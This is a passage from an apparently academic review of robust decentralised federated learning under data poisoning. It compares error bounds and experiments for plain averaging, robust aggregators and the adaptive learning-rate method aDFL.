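$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla f(\theta)+\delta\,\bar g(\theta)=\nabla f(\theta)+\delta\,\{\bar g(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta)\}.$$

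The last term is the whole effect of the poisoned clients, and its length is at most $\delta A$.

An error of limited size in the gradient does limited harm. Suppose that every gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameter and that $\alpha\le1/L$. If $e^t$ is the difference between $\nabla f(\bar\theta^{\,t})$ and the gradient that the mean follows, a standard inequality gives

$$f(\bar\theta^{\,t+1})\le f(\bar\theta^{\,t})-\frac\alpha2\|\nabla f(\bar\theta^{\,t})\|^2+\frac\alpha2\|e^t\|^2 .$$

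The loss falls in every round in which $\nabla f$ is longer than $e^t$. Since the loss has a lower limit, the squared gradient cannot stay above the squared error for long. Adding up $K$ rounds with $\alpha=1/\sqrt K$, and allowing for the clients' disagreement, gives a bound on the normal clients' average squared gradient:

$$\frac{4\{f(\theta^0)-f^*\}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{c_W}{K}+4\delta^2A^2 ,$$

where $f^*$ is the lower limit of the loss and $\theta^0$ is the common starting point. Only $c_W$ depends on the network's connectivity, and its term disappears as training gets longer. The floor is of order $\delta^2A^2$ on every connected network.

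The guarantee still takes longer to apply on a sparse network. The theorem requires at least $L^2$ rounds and at least $24L^2(1-\gamma)^2/\gamma^2$ rounds, where $\gamma$ is the spectral gap. A line of ten clients with weight 1/3 on every link has a gap of about 0.033, so it needs about $21{,}000\,L^2$ rounds, compared with $L^2$ for a fully linked network.

### The floor for robust rules

Each client applies a robust rule only to its own neighbourhood, so the rule's guarantees depend on the *local contamination rate* $\delta_{\max}$, the largest fraction of poisoned clients in any normal client's neighbourhood, counting the client itself. If every client weights all members of its neighbourhood equally, $\delta_{\max}$ equals the largest Byzantine weight in the analysis of clipped gossip.

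For a rule with contraction constant $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ and a doubly stochastic virtual matrix, such as IOS, Peng and colleagues prove a floor of order

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{agg}}^2\,\xi^2}{(1-\nu-4\rho_{\text{agg}})^2},\qquad \nu=\max_m\sum_{k}\Big|w_{mk}-\frac1R\Big| ,$$

where $w_{mk}$ are the entries of the virtual matrix. For IOS with few poisoned neighbours in a well-connected network, this is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$. Rules with an unbalanced virtual matrix, such as the trimmed mean and FABA, have a further term for the imbalance.

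This bound improves on the earlier one by Wu, Chen and Ling, in which $\rho_{\text{agg}}^2$ was multiplied by $R$. The requirement on the rule is also looser, because $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ has to be below $(1-\nu)/4$ instead of a limit that shrinks like $1/\sqrt R$. For example, in a two-castle network of ten clients, one of them poisoned, each client has links to all but one of the others. For IOS, $\nu$ is then 2/9, so the new limit is about 0.19, while the old limit was below 0.042. If IOS always discards the poisoned message, its $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is 1/8, so the new theorem covers this case and the old one did not.

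The condition $\nu<1$ is hard to meet in sparse networks. If a normal client receives nothing from $u$ of the normal clients, those zero weights add $u/R$ to its row sum. Its other weights must then exceed $1/R$ by a total of at least $u/R$, so the row sum is at least $2u/R$. Each normal client's neighbourhood, including itself, must therefore contain more than half of the normal clients. A network of 100 normal clients with ten links each fails this condition however the links are arranged. Robust rules may still work on such a network, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

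If $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the floors are of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for plain averaging and $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ for IOS, so the predicted floor for IOS is $(\delta_{\max}/\delta)^2$ times higher. With one poisoned client in ten ($\delta = 1/10$), this factor is about 1.2 when the local rate $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/9 and about 11 when it is 1/3.

### Lower bounds and a fair comparison

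Two upper bounds cannot show which method is better, because one of them may be loose. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove lower bounds. Their proofs again use the fact that unusual but sound data can look the same as bad data.

Suppose a server receives nine messages of 0 and one of 1, and one of the ten clients is poisoned. The correct average of the normal clients' messages is 0 if the poisoned client sent the 1, and 1/9 if it sent one of the zeros. A rule that must return the normal clients' value whenever they all agree has to output 0, which is right in the first case and off by 0.111 in the second. The plain average outputs 0.1, which is off by 0.1 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. The second case is common when the normal clients have very different data.

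Peng and colleagues (2024) use this argument to prove a lower bound on the error of order $\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$ for every method that doesn't use clients' identities. With a server, plain averaging therefore has the best order of error possible for such methods when $A$ is at most of order $\xi$.

The 2026 paper extends the argument to networks that use *majority-dominant* rules, which output the common value whenever all normal messages are identical and form a majority. The trimmed mean and FABA have this property, and so does IOS if the weight of poisoned messages is within a limit. Rules that clip messages lack it because they always keep part of each message.

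The proof uses a network of four normal and four poisoned clients. Each normal client is linked to the other three and to two poisoned clients, and each poisoned client is linked to two normal ones. In the first scenario, all normal clients have label 1 and all poisoned ones have label 2. In the second, two normal clients have label 2 and all other clients have label 1. Counting its own, each normal client receives four messages for label 1 and two for label 2 in both scenarios. A majority-dominant rule then trains a model for label 1 alone, which is correct in the first scenario but ignores two normal clients in the second. The error in at least one scenario is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$, which matches the upper bound for IOS when $A$ and $\xi$ are comparable.

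These bounds establish how the worst-case errors grow with the two contamination rates, but not which method has the lower error on a particular network. In the example, the global rate is 1/2 and the local rate is 1/3, and in every network that the proof constructs, the global rate is at least as high as the local one. Plain averaging has the better guarantee when the global rate is lower, so the proof contains no network that favours it. For plain averaging, the factor in front of $\delta^2$ is also 4 in the upper bound and 1/8 in the lower one, so a predicted ratio of 1.2 is far too small to show which method is better. The evidence for plain averaging on specific networks therefore comes from experiments.

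### Experiments on three networks

Peng and colleagues trained a softmax classifier on the MNIST digits and a deep network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Nine of the ten clients were normal, and the poisoned one reversed its labels, so that in MNIST a 0 was labelled 9 and a 3 was labelled 6.

They split the images among clients in three ways. In the first, every client had a similar mix of classes. In the second, the mixes differed mildly. In the third, no two clients shared a class, so each client had one digit for MNIST or ten classes for CIFAR-100.

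In the two-castle network, the local contamination rate was 1/9. In the line, the poisoned client sat between normal ones and split them into two groups with no direct link. In the fan, the nine normal clients formed a line and each was also linked to the poisoned client. The two end clients had only one normal neighbour each, so a third of their neighbourhood, counting the client itself, was poisoned.

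| Network | Similar data | Mildly different data | Very different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules close to the result without an attack | FABA and IOS most accurate | Plain averaging among the most accurate, most others worse |
| Line | All rules close to the result without an attack | All rules lose accuracy | Plain averaging most accurate, with sharp losses for the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS and the geometric median |
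| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS ahead of plain averaging | Robust rules begin to lose accuracy | Plain averaging most accurate, with sharp losses for the trimmed mean, FABA and IOS |

When clients hold very different data, only the poisoned client has images of its classes, so no defence can protect about a tenth of the classes. A robust rule that discards a normal client's messages can lose that client's classes as well.

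The line and the fan also show that an honest but poisoned client can be useful. In the line, the two groups lose contact if they discard its messages, as hospitals A and C did without B. In the fan, it shortens the paths between the normal clients. With the hub, the Metropolis–Hastings weights used in the experiments give a spectral gap of about 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the line of nine normal clients alone. Plain averaging keeps the faster mixing that comes with the larger gap, but it gives the hub's parameters a weight of 1/10.

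The predicted ratio of 11 is only a rough guide for the fan. All the robust rules in the comparison have $\nu>1$ there, so their upper bound does not hold and their error could be larger than the ratio implies.

In a further experiment, researchers trained ResNet34, a larger model, on Tiny ImageNet over the two-castle network. Plain averaging was less accurate than the robust rules when clients' data were similar or mildly different, but came a close second to the geometric median when the data were very different. It stayed in the top three when the number of poisoned clients rose to two or three, and when the network grew to 20 or 30 clients.

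### Accuracies from systems with a server

The 2024 study measured in more detail how the choice of rule depends on the data. Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten clients and a server. They varied the share of labels that the single poisoned client flipped, and drew each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution, where a low parameter means that most clients have only a few digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent. LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, clusters the clients' gradients and discards the cluster it identifies as suspicious.

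| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
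| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Robust rules reduce accuracy even without an attack. With the most uneven data and no wrong labels, the trimmed mean is 14.5 percentage points less accurate than the plain average, and FABA and LFighter lose almost eight points.

The study covered six Dirichlet parameters and six flipping rates, and plain averaging was the most accurate in 21 of the 36 combinations. At the highest parameter, 5, it came first at only one flipping rate. That number rose by one with each step towards more uneven data, reaching all six at a parameter of 0.01. The margins at the two highest parameters are below half a point, so the order there may be due to chance.

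When every label was flipped, however, plain averaging performed best only on the most uneven data. At a parameter of 0.1, it scored more than 11 points below LFighter. The normal clients probably still had enough images of every digit at that setting, so discarding the poisoned client did no harm. A defence such as LFighter would be better for a network where complete label reversal is expected and clients differ moderately.

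### Where the advantage ends

Similar data favour robust rules because $\xi$ is then small. Their floor shrinks with $\xi^2$, while the floor for plain averaging remains at $\delta^2A^2$. The 2024 analysis has the same constants in both upper bounds, so plain averaging has the lower one if

$$\frac A\xi<\frac{\rho_{\text{agg}}}{\delta}.$$

When $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ is less than 1, no robust rule can have a constant below it, as the example of nine zeros and a 1 shows for $\delta=0.1$. Plain averaging has a smaller bound than a rule at this limit when $A$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$ at a contamination rate of 10%, and less than $2.5\,\xi$ at 30%. Actual rules have larger constants, so plain averaging is preferable over a wider range of $A$.

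Plain averaging also needs a doubly stochastic mixing matrix. If each client in the fan weighted every member of its neighbourhood equally, the poisoned hub would have $10/44$, or about 23%, of the long-run influence instead of 10%, and its contribution to the floor would be about five times as large.

The guarantee also requires a finite $A$, so it does not cover Byzantine clients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows in theory that Byzantine attacks can also increase the generalisation error more than poisoned data can. Operators who cannot rule out deliberate attacks on their network's software therefore have reason to use a robust rule despite its drawbacks.

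The error bound for plain averaging holds even if most clients are poisoned, whereas robust rules need most clients to be normal. This advantage has little practical use because a model can have a bounded error and still have learned nothing, as in the regression where half the clients had flipped responses.

### Comparison with the statistical bias

The floor $\delta^2A^2$ has the same form as the squared bias of order $\varrho^2\|\bar b\|^2$ that Wu, Wang and colleagues derive for the pooled estimator. Both measure how far the abnormal clients shift the average gradient.

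Without sampling noise, the two agree exactly in the regression with flipped responses. A normal client's expected gradient is $\theta-\theta_0$ and a flipped client's is $\theta+\theta_0$. These differ by $2\theta_0$ at every $\theta$, so $A$ is 6.3 and $\delta^2A^2$ is $40\delta^2$. The squared bias of the pooled estimate was $40\varrho^2$.

In other cases the two differ because $A$ limits the largest deviation, whereas $\bar b$ is an average in which opposite errors cancel. For the two hospital instruments with opposite errors of 2 units, $A$ is still 2 and the floor does not drop to zero. The two analyses also cover different kinds of corruption. If the abnormal clients' features are altered, their loss has a different curvature, and the gap between their gradient and the normal clients' grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away. Then no finite $A$ exists, but the statistical result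 still applies because it restricts the parameters to a bounded region.

The most important difference is whether all normal clients have the same best parameter. In the lower-bound example, two normal clients have a different best parameter from the other two, so even unlimited data cannot reveal which clients are poisoned. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume that all normal clients share $\theta_0$, which removes this ambiguity once there are enough data. Under that assumption, the bias of order $\varrho^2\|\bar b\|^2$ limits plain averaging but not every method.

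## Giving suspicious clients smaller learning rates

Robust aggregators change what a client does with its neighbours' messages. Wu, Wang and colleagues propose *adaptive decentralised federated learning* (aDFL), which keeps plain averaging but shrinks the learning rate of clients whose data look wrong. Such a client still averages its neighbours' parameters and sends on the result, but its own data barely change that result. If all normal clients share the true parameter $\theta_0$, aDFL can match the oracle estimator, which uses only the normal clients' data.

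### Why unequal learning rates work

Lowering every client's learning rate leaves the pooled bias in place. Suppose instead that client $m$ takes steps of size $\alpha\omega_m$, with a weight $\omega_m$ between 0 and 1. For clients that estimate a mean from local averages $c_m$, the update is

$$\theta_m^{\,t+1}=(1-\alpha\omega_m)\,\tilde\theta_m^{\,t}+\alpha\omega_m c_m ,$$

where $\tilde\theta_m^{\,t}$ is the neighbourhood average. Multiply by the influence weights $\pi_m$ and add up over the clients. At the resting point, the averaging terms cancel and leave $\sum_m\pi_m\omega_m(c_m-\tilde\theta_m)=0$. When $\alpha$ is small, all clients hold nearly the same value, which must then be

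$$\theta^*\approx\frac{\sum_m\pi_m\omega_m c_m}{\sum_m\pi_m\omega_m}.$$

A client's data affects the estimate in proportion to the client's influence weight times its learning-rate weight $\omega_m$. Halving every $\omega_m$ leaves the estimate unchanged, but setting one of them to zero removes that client's data from the estimate.

A suspicious client's links stay useful when its learning rate is reduced, because it still passes information between its neighbours. Suppose B, the middle hospital in the line of three, has worthless records, and A and C have local averages of 3 and 9. With $\omega_B=0$ and the balanced weights, A and C settle at 5.25 and 6.75 when $\alpha=0.1$, and both approach 6 as $\alpha$ falls. If they refused B's messages, they would settle at their own averages of 3 and 9.

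### The two stages

Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so aDFL estimates them from a first run of training.

In the first stage, the clients run an ordinary algorithm, for example plain decentralised gradient descent. Client $m$ ends with a rough estimate $\hat\theta_{\text{init}}^{(m)}$.

In the second stage, each client computes the gradient of its own loss at that estimate and sets

$$\hat\omega_m=\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\|\nabla L_m(\hat\theta_{\text{init}}^{(m)})\|\big).$$

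The clients then train again from their first estimates, with client $m$ using the learning rate $\alpha\hat\omega_m$. The tuning parameter $\lambda$ controls how much a large gradient reduces a client's learning rate. No client has to evaluate its neighbours or know how many of them are abnormal.

Close to $\theta_0$, a normal client's gradient is only sampling noise, while an abnormal client's is close to its gradient bias.

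If the first estimate is biased, normal clients have large gradients too. But the gradients of all clients sum to zero at the pooled estimate, so if the clients within each group are alike, an abnormal client's gradient is $(1-\varrho)/\varrho$ times as large as a normal client's, regardless of the corruption. This ratio is 4 when 20% of clients are abnormal and 1.5 when 40% are. If more than half are abnormal, the ratio is below 1, and aDFL would suppress the normal clients instead.

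### Twenty flipped clients in a hundred

The following calculation shows how much two stages can achieve in the regression with flipped responses. It ignores sampling noise and assumes a small learning rate, a balanced network and $\lambda=0.92$, the largest value in Wu, Wang and colleagues' simulations.

With twenty flipped clients, plain averaging ends at $0.6\,\theta_0$, at a distance of 1.26 from the truth. There a normal client's gradient has length $0.4\,\|\theta_0\|=1.26$ and a flipped client's has length $1.6\,\|\theta_0\|=5.06$. The weights are

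$$e^{-0.92\times1.26}\approx0.31\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-0.92\times5.06}\approx0.009 .$$

The flipped clients' share of the total weight falls from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.0095}{0.2\times0.0095+0.8\times0.312}\approx0.75\%.$$

The flipped clients' best parameter is $2\|\theta_0\|=6.3$ away from the true parameter, so the second run ends about 0.05 from the truth. This remaining bias is smaller than the sampling error of $\sqrt{50/8000}\approx0.08$ that the oracle estimator has even though it knows exactly which clients are abnormal.

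The same calculation for the other two corruptions is less favourable after one round of weighting.

| Corruption | Weight of a normal client | Weight of an abnormal client | Bias of plain averaging | Bias after aDFL | Bias after repeating the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped responses | 0.31 | 0.009 | 1.26 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Five relevant features | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
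| Altered features | 0.39 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

The last column uses the aDFL estimate as a new first estimate and recomputes the weights, which Wu, Wang and colleagues call multi-stage aDFL. Repeating helps because normal clients' gradients shrink as the estimate improves, while most abnormal clients' gradients grow. For altered features, the abnormal gradient length grows from about 4 to almost 15, because the first estimate had moved a long way towards fitting those clients.

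Repeating the weighted run matters most when many clients are abnormal. With 40% of responses flipped, the bias is 2.53 for plain averaging, 1.09 after one weighted run, 0.09 after two and 0.015 after three. Repetition cannot make up for a $\lambda$ that is too small. At $\lambda=0.18$, the smallest value in the simulations, one weighted run with 20% of responses flipped leaves a bias of 0.70, and further runs never reduce it below about 0.55.

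Smaller weights also slow the second run. With normal clients weighted 0.31, it needs about three times as many rounds as an unweighted run. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the clients exchange messages to find the largest weight in the network, then divide their own weights by it. In the example, this gives normal clients a weight of 1 and flipped ones 0.03. The ratios between weights stay the same, so the resting point at a small learning rate doesn't change.

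### The error for any set of weights

Theorem 2 of the paper covers arbitrary weights, however the clients arrive at them. It uses three summaries:

- $\bar\omega^{\mathcal G}$ is the sum of the normal clients' weights divided by $M$.
- $\bar\omega^{\mathcal A}$ is the root-mean-square weight of the abnormal clients.
- $\bar\Delta$ is the root-mean-square distance of all weights from the ideal ones, which are 1 for normal clients and 0 for abnormal ones.

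The theorem assumes the same conditions on data, loss and network as the result on the pooled estimate. The learning rate and the imbalance must be small, the clients must start close to the oracle estimator, and $M$ must grow more slowly than $n^4$. With probability tending to one, the clients' root-mean-square distance from the oracle estimator then ends up below

$$\frac{C}{\bar\omega^{\mathcal G}}\Big[\{\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)\}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\sqrt\varrho\Big)+\varrho\,\bar\omega^{\mathcal A}+\frac{\bar\Delta}{\sqrt N}\Big].$$

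The network term, which contains $\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)$, resembles the distance from the pooled estimator under plain averaging. To match the oracle when a fixed share of clients is abnormal, $\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)$ must still be $o(1/\sqrt N)$. The $\sqrt\varrho$ stays in the bound even if every abnormal client has weight zero and takes no gradient steps, so the bound is probably loose in that case.

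The term $\varrho\,\bar\omega^{\mathcal A}$ is the bias that remains. Its more detailed form also includes the length of the gradient bias and the curvature. For the flipped clients, the detailed form gives $0.2\times6.3\times0.0095/0.25\approx0.05$, which agrees with the direct calculation. Matching the oracle requires $\bar\omega^{\mathcal A}/\bar\omega^{\mathcal G}$ to be $o(1/(\varrho\sqrt N))$.

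The last term covers the information lost when normal clients have weights other than 1. It is negligible if $\bar\Delta/\bar\omega^{\mathcal G}$ tends to zero. In the example, this ratio is about 2.5 because normal clients have a weight of 0.31, even though giving all normal clients the same weight loses no information. Dividing the weights by the largest one reduces the ratio to about 0.02.

The bound also has a temporary part, which shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha\bar\omega^{\mathcal G}\kappa/8$ each round, where $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature of the clients' expected losses at their own best parameters.

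### When the estimated weights are good enough

Theorem 3 covers the exponential weights when the first stage is plain decentralised gradient descent. It requires $\lambda$ to be at least of order $\log N$ and at most of order $\sqrt n/M^{1/8}$.

The lower limit makes the abnormal clients' weights small enough. If an abnormal client's gradient has length $g$, its weight is $e^{-\lambda g}$, which is below $1/\sqrt N$ when

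$$\lambda>\frac{\log N}{2g}.$$

The upper limit on $\lambda$ is needed because normal clients have gradients of length of order $1/\sqrt n$ even at the true parameter, so a $\lambda$ much larger than $\sqrt n$ would shrink their weights almost to zero. The factor $M^{1/8}$ allows for the longest gradient among $M$ clients, and its exponent is $1/8$ because the analysis bounds eighth moments.

If, in addition, $M$ grows, the fraction $\varrho$ tends to zero, and $\alpha$ and $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ are small enough, the distance from the oracle estimator is at most

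$$C\,e^{c\lambda\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|}\Big\{\frac{\lambda\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt N}+o\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the pooled estimator. The result matches the oracle if $\lambda\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|$ tends to zero. Since $\lambda$ need only grow like $\log N$, the first estimate can be far less accurate than $1/\sqrt N$. An error that shrinks faster than $1/\log N$ is enough, and the second run does the rest. For plain averaging, this means that the fraction of abnormal clients must shrink faster than $1/\log N$.

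Corollary 1 drops the requirement that $\varrho$ shrink. The first stage may use any method, including a robust aggregator, and the fraction may be anything below one half, as long as the first estimates meet two requirements. Their average $\bar\theta_{\text{init}}$ must be accurate enough to keep $\lambda\|\bar\theta_{\text{init}}-\theta_0\|$ bounded, and for a match with the oracle this product must tend to zero. The clients must also agree very closely, with

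$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat\theta_{\text{init}}^{(m)}-\bar\theta_{\text{init}}\big\|^2=o\Big(\frac1{N^2}\Big).$$

With 10,000 observations in total and $\lambda$ near 1, the typical disagreement must be well below 0.0001, which plain decentralised gradient descent can achieve only with a very small learning rate. Wu, Wang and colleagues also suggest gradient tracking, in which clients correct for differences between their local gradients and so reach agreement without a tiny learning rate. Gradient tracking needs a symmetric, doubly stochastic mixing matrix.

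There is a further restriction on the size of the network, because the weights and the second run's gradients come from the same data. If the first estimate is off in some direction, a normal client whose sampling error happens to point the same way has a shorter gradient there and gets more weight. This pulls the result back towards the first estimate. Normal clients' weights vary by about $\lambda/\sqrt n$ and their gradients by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the pull can be of order $\lambda/n$. It is negligible next to $1/\sqrt N$ only if $\lambda^2M\ll n$. With $\lambda$ of order $\log N$, this becomes

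$$M(\log N)^2\ll n .$$

Ten clients with 100,000 observations each satisfy this comfortably, since the left side is about 1,900. A hundred clients would each need about a million observations for the left side to fall to 3% of $n$.

### Choosing λ

A larger $\lambda$ removes more bias but gives less weight to normal clients whose gradients are large by chance. Ordinary cross-validation, which picks the setting with the lowest average loss on held-out data, would choose $\lambda$ badly because the abnormal clients' held-out data are also corrupted. In the regression with twenty flipped clients, the expected loss over all clients is lower at the biased pooled estimate (3.7) than at the true parameter (4.5).

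The *pessimistic decentralised cross-validation* of Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore compares candidates by a weighted loss on held-out data. If the validation weights are the training weights scaled to sum to one, the loss in the example is about 2.5 for $\lambda=0.18$ and 0.65 for $\lambda=0.92$. The lowest possible loss is 0.5, which comes from noise alone.

The procedure is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for sampling variability. Without the penalty, a very large $\lambda$ could be selected because it concentrates the weight on a few clients whose held-out loss may be low by chance. Suppose each client holds back 20 observations. The validation loss at the true parameter then has a standard error of about 0.02 with 80 equally weighted normal clients, compared with about 0.11 when nearly all the weight is on two clients.

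Wu, Wang and colleagues concede that, even with the penalty, concentrated weights can move the weighted loss away from the loss that matters when normal clients differ. For example, a hospital with easily predicted patients has a low loss for reasons unrelated to $\lambda$, so a candidate that favours this hospital looks better than it is. They suggest two future improvements, which are evaluating all candidates with the same weights or centring each client's losses.

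### Simulations

Wu, Wang and colleagues compared aDFL with six other methods on the same regression: plain decentralised gradient descent, BRIDGE with the trimmed mean and with the median, clipped gossip, and two versions of SLBRN, a Byzantine-robust method for models with many parameters. They used the three corruptions in the table above, the directed circle with 5 or 30 neighbours per client, and random undirected networks of two densities. They repeated each setting 20 times and measured the mean squared error of the normal clients.

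As the fraction of abnormal clients rose, error increased markedly for every method except aDFL, which had the lowest error. Most of the other robust methods still beat plain averaging, and they improved when each client received information from 30 others instead of 5. Neither version of SLBRN converged on the directed circle network.

The circle with five neighbours is a hard test for rules that rely on most of a client's neighbours being normal. With 20 abnormal clients in random positions, about four of the 80 normal clients have three or more abnormal neighbours. BRIDGE's guarantee for 20 Byzantine clients would require 41 neighbours per client, more than even the denser circle has. The competing methods give up some performance to protect against arbitrary messages, which no client sends in this experiment, so the comparison favours aDFL's narrower assumptions.

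In a further test, each normal client had its own distribution of features, but the relationship between features and response stayed the same. With 20% abnormal clients, this changed the logarithm of aDFL's error by at most 0.13, compared with more than 0.35 in some settings for BRIDGE and clipped gossip. If these are natural logarithms, the changes are about 14% and more than 42%.

### Comparing the theory with the simulations

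The simulations violate several conditions for matching the oracle. With $M=n=100$, $M(\log N)^2$ is about 8,500 but should be far below 100. If all constants are 1, the theorem's range for $\lambda$ is empty, because its lower end, $\log N$, is 9.2 and its upper end, $\sqrt n/M^{1/8}$, is 5.6. The simulations choose $\lambda$ from a grid between $\log(n)/25$ and $\log(n)/5$, or 0.18 to 0.92, which is at most a tenth of $\log N$.

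Following the lower limit would ruin the method at this sample size. With $\lambda=9.2$ and twenty flipped clients, a normal client's weight would be about 0.00001. Dividing all the weights by the largest would restore the speed, but normal clients would still be weighted unevenly. A client whose gradient is 0.2 longer than another's would have less than a sixth of the other's weight, and differences of that size arise by chance with 100 observations.

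The constants explain why a much smaller $\lambda$ works. The lower limit is meant to push abnormal weights below $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 here. A flipped client's gradient has length 5.06 at the pooled estimate, so this requires $\lambda>0.91$. The largest $\lambda$ in the grid just meets this requirement and keeps $\lambda^2M$ at about 85, only slightly below $n$.

The corruption with five relevant features fits less well. The abnormal gradient has a norm of only 1.79 at the pooled estimate, so weights below 0.01 would require $\lambda$ to be at least 2.6. With $\lambda=0.92$, repeated weighting leaves a bias of about 0.08, as large as the oracle's sampling error. The noise-free calculation thus predicts that aDFL does much better than plain averaging in this setting but does not quite match the oracle.

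The condition on the first estimate also fails, since with 20% flipped, $\lambda\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|$ is about 1.2 instead of close to zero. This does little harm in the example because all normal clients lose weight equally, whereas in the theorem, any loss of weight counts as a departure from the ideal. The simulations support the mechanism behind Theorem 3, but they are too far from its conditions to confirm the rate at which the error shrinks.

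### Tests on images

Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with 50 clients on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They either divided the images at random or gave each client images from only five of the ten classes. Abnormal clients either had every label moved up by one, with 9 becoming 0, or had their images dimmed to 30% intensity and covered with strong random noise.

For MNIST, the clients trained LeNet5, a small network with 44,426 parameters. For CIFAR-10, they adapted VGG16, pretrained on ImageNet, by adjusting 5,130 parameters. A linear classifier with 512 input features and ten outputs has the same number of parameters, so the CIFAR-10 task was apparently softmax regression on fixed features, which has a convex loss. The CIFAR-10 task is therefore much closer to the theory than the LeNet5 task, whose loss is not convex.

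Training ran for 9,000 rounds with a learning rate that fell in steps, from 0.1 to 0.01 for MNIST and from 1 to 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The clients recalculated their weights at every step, so these tests used a form of the multi-stage method. Clipped gossip and SLBRN were very sensitive to the learning rate, and the researchers tuned the schedules for both separately.

With flipped labels, uneven classes and random networks, aDFL had the best accuracy and was comparable to the oracle in almost all settings. The competing methods lost accuracy as abnormal clients became more common or network links became fewer. The paper plots these results as curves over training, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

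### Mild biases that look normal

The theorems' minimum length for gradient biases excludes clients that are wrong enough to do harm but have gradients that look normal.

After weighting, a client with a gradient of length $g$ contributes $g\,e^{-\lambda g}$, which reaches its maximum of $1/(e\lambda)$ at $g=1/\lambda$. Moderately biased clients therefore do the most harm, and very biased clients do almost none. Suppose 20 of the 100 clients share the same bias, $\lambda=0.92$, and the clients repeat the second stage until the estimate settles. Without sampling noise, a bias of length 1.2 leaves an error of about 0.11, which is more than the flipped responses leave with a bias of 6.3. Any bias between about 0.5 and 2.2 leaves an error at least as large as the oracle's sampling error of 0.08. Sampling noise makes mild biases even harder to recognise, because a normal client's gradient has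 length about 0.7 even at the true parameter.

More data doesn't remove this weakness. With 10,000 observations per client and $\lambda$ at the top of the same grid, now 1.84, the worst error is about 0.055, half its previous value. The oracle's sampling error, however, falls to about 0.008, a tenth of its previous value. The most damaging bias shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, so a guarantee for one fixed bias is a poor guide to the error under the worst bias at a given sample size.

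Statisticians know this problem from methods that set small regression coefficients to zero. Some of these methods have an "oracle property", meaning that with enough data they do as well as if the zero coefficients were known in advance. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, proved that the property holds only for each fixed parameter separately. The worst-case squared error of such a method, multiplied by the sample size, grows without limit as the sample grows, because of coefficients that are close to zero but nonzero. Their theorem does not apply directly to aDFL, which never sets a weight to exactly zero or one, but mildly biased clients are analogous to those small coefficients.

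Some of the loss is unavoidable. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) describes a simpler problem, in which an analyst combines a sound randomised trial with a larger data set whose bias is unknown. Using the trial alone gives the lowest worst-case error if the bias may exceed the trial's sampling error, and pooling the data does if it cannot. An analyst who does not know which case applies cannot achieve the lowest worst-case error in both. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) summarises the result: unless outside information limits the bias, no confidence interval that is valid for every bias can be shorter than the trial's own by more than a constant factor. aDFL's problem is harder because nobody knows which data are sound.

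Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) address this uncertainty in *Robust Inference for Federated Meta-Learning*. They note that most methods for combining sites assume that outlying sites are perfectly separated from the majority. Their confidence intervals remain valid despite errors in selecting sites, provided that more than half of the sites share one parameter. In their simulations, intervals based on majority voting, the median and a form of the bootstrap all contained the true value too rarely. They applied their method to the mortality risk of COVID-19 patients at 16 healthcare centres representing 275 hospitals. The method compares summary statistics from every pair of sites, so it needs more than messages between neighbours. aDFL gives an estimate without an interval, and an interval that treated its weights as known would probably be too short when some clients are mildly biased.

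### Normal clients with long gradients

A normal client can also have a long gradient. Suppose one of the 80 normal clients in the regression has features with twice the usual standard deviation. Its loss has four times the curvature, so at the pooled estimate its gradient has norm 4.9, close to a flipped client's 5.1. Its first weight is therefore about 0.01, although its data are more informative than any other client's. Here the repeated version corrects the mistake. After one weighted run the estimate is close to $\theta_0$, the client's gradient norm falls to about 0.2, and its weight rises to about 0.85.

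Repeating the stages doesn't help if a normal client's best parameter differs from the others'. In the earlier example of nine clients with a local mean of 0 and one with a local mean of 2, the correct average is 0.2 if all ten are normal. With $\lambda=0.92$, aDFL gives the tenth client a weight of 0.19 and the others 0.83, so the estimate falls to 0.05, and further stages move it closer to zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues exclude such clients by assumption, and their tests with uneven data don't include any.

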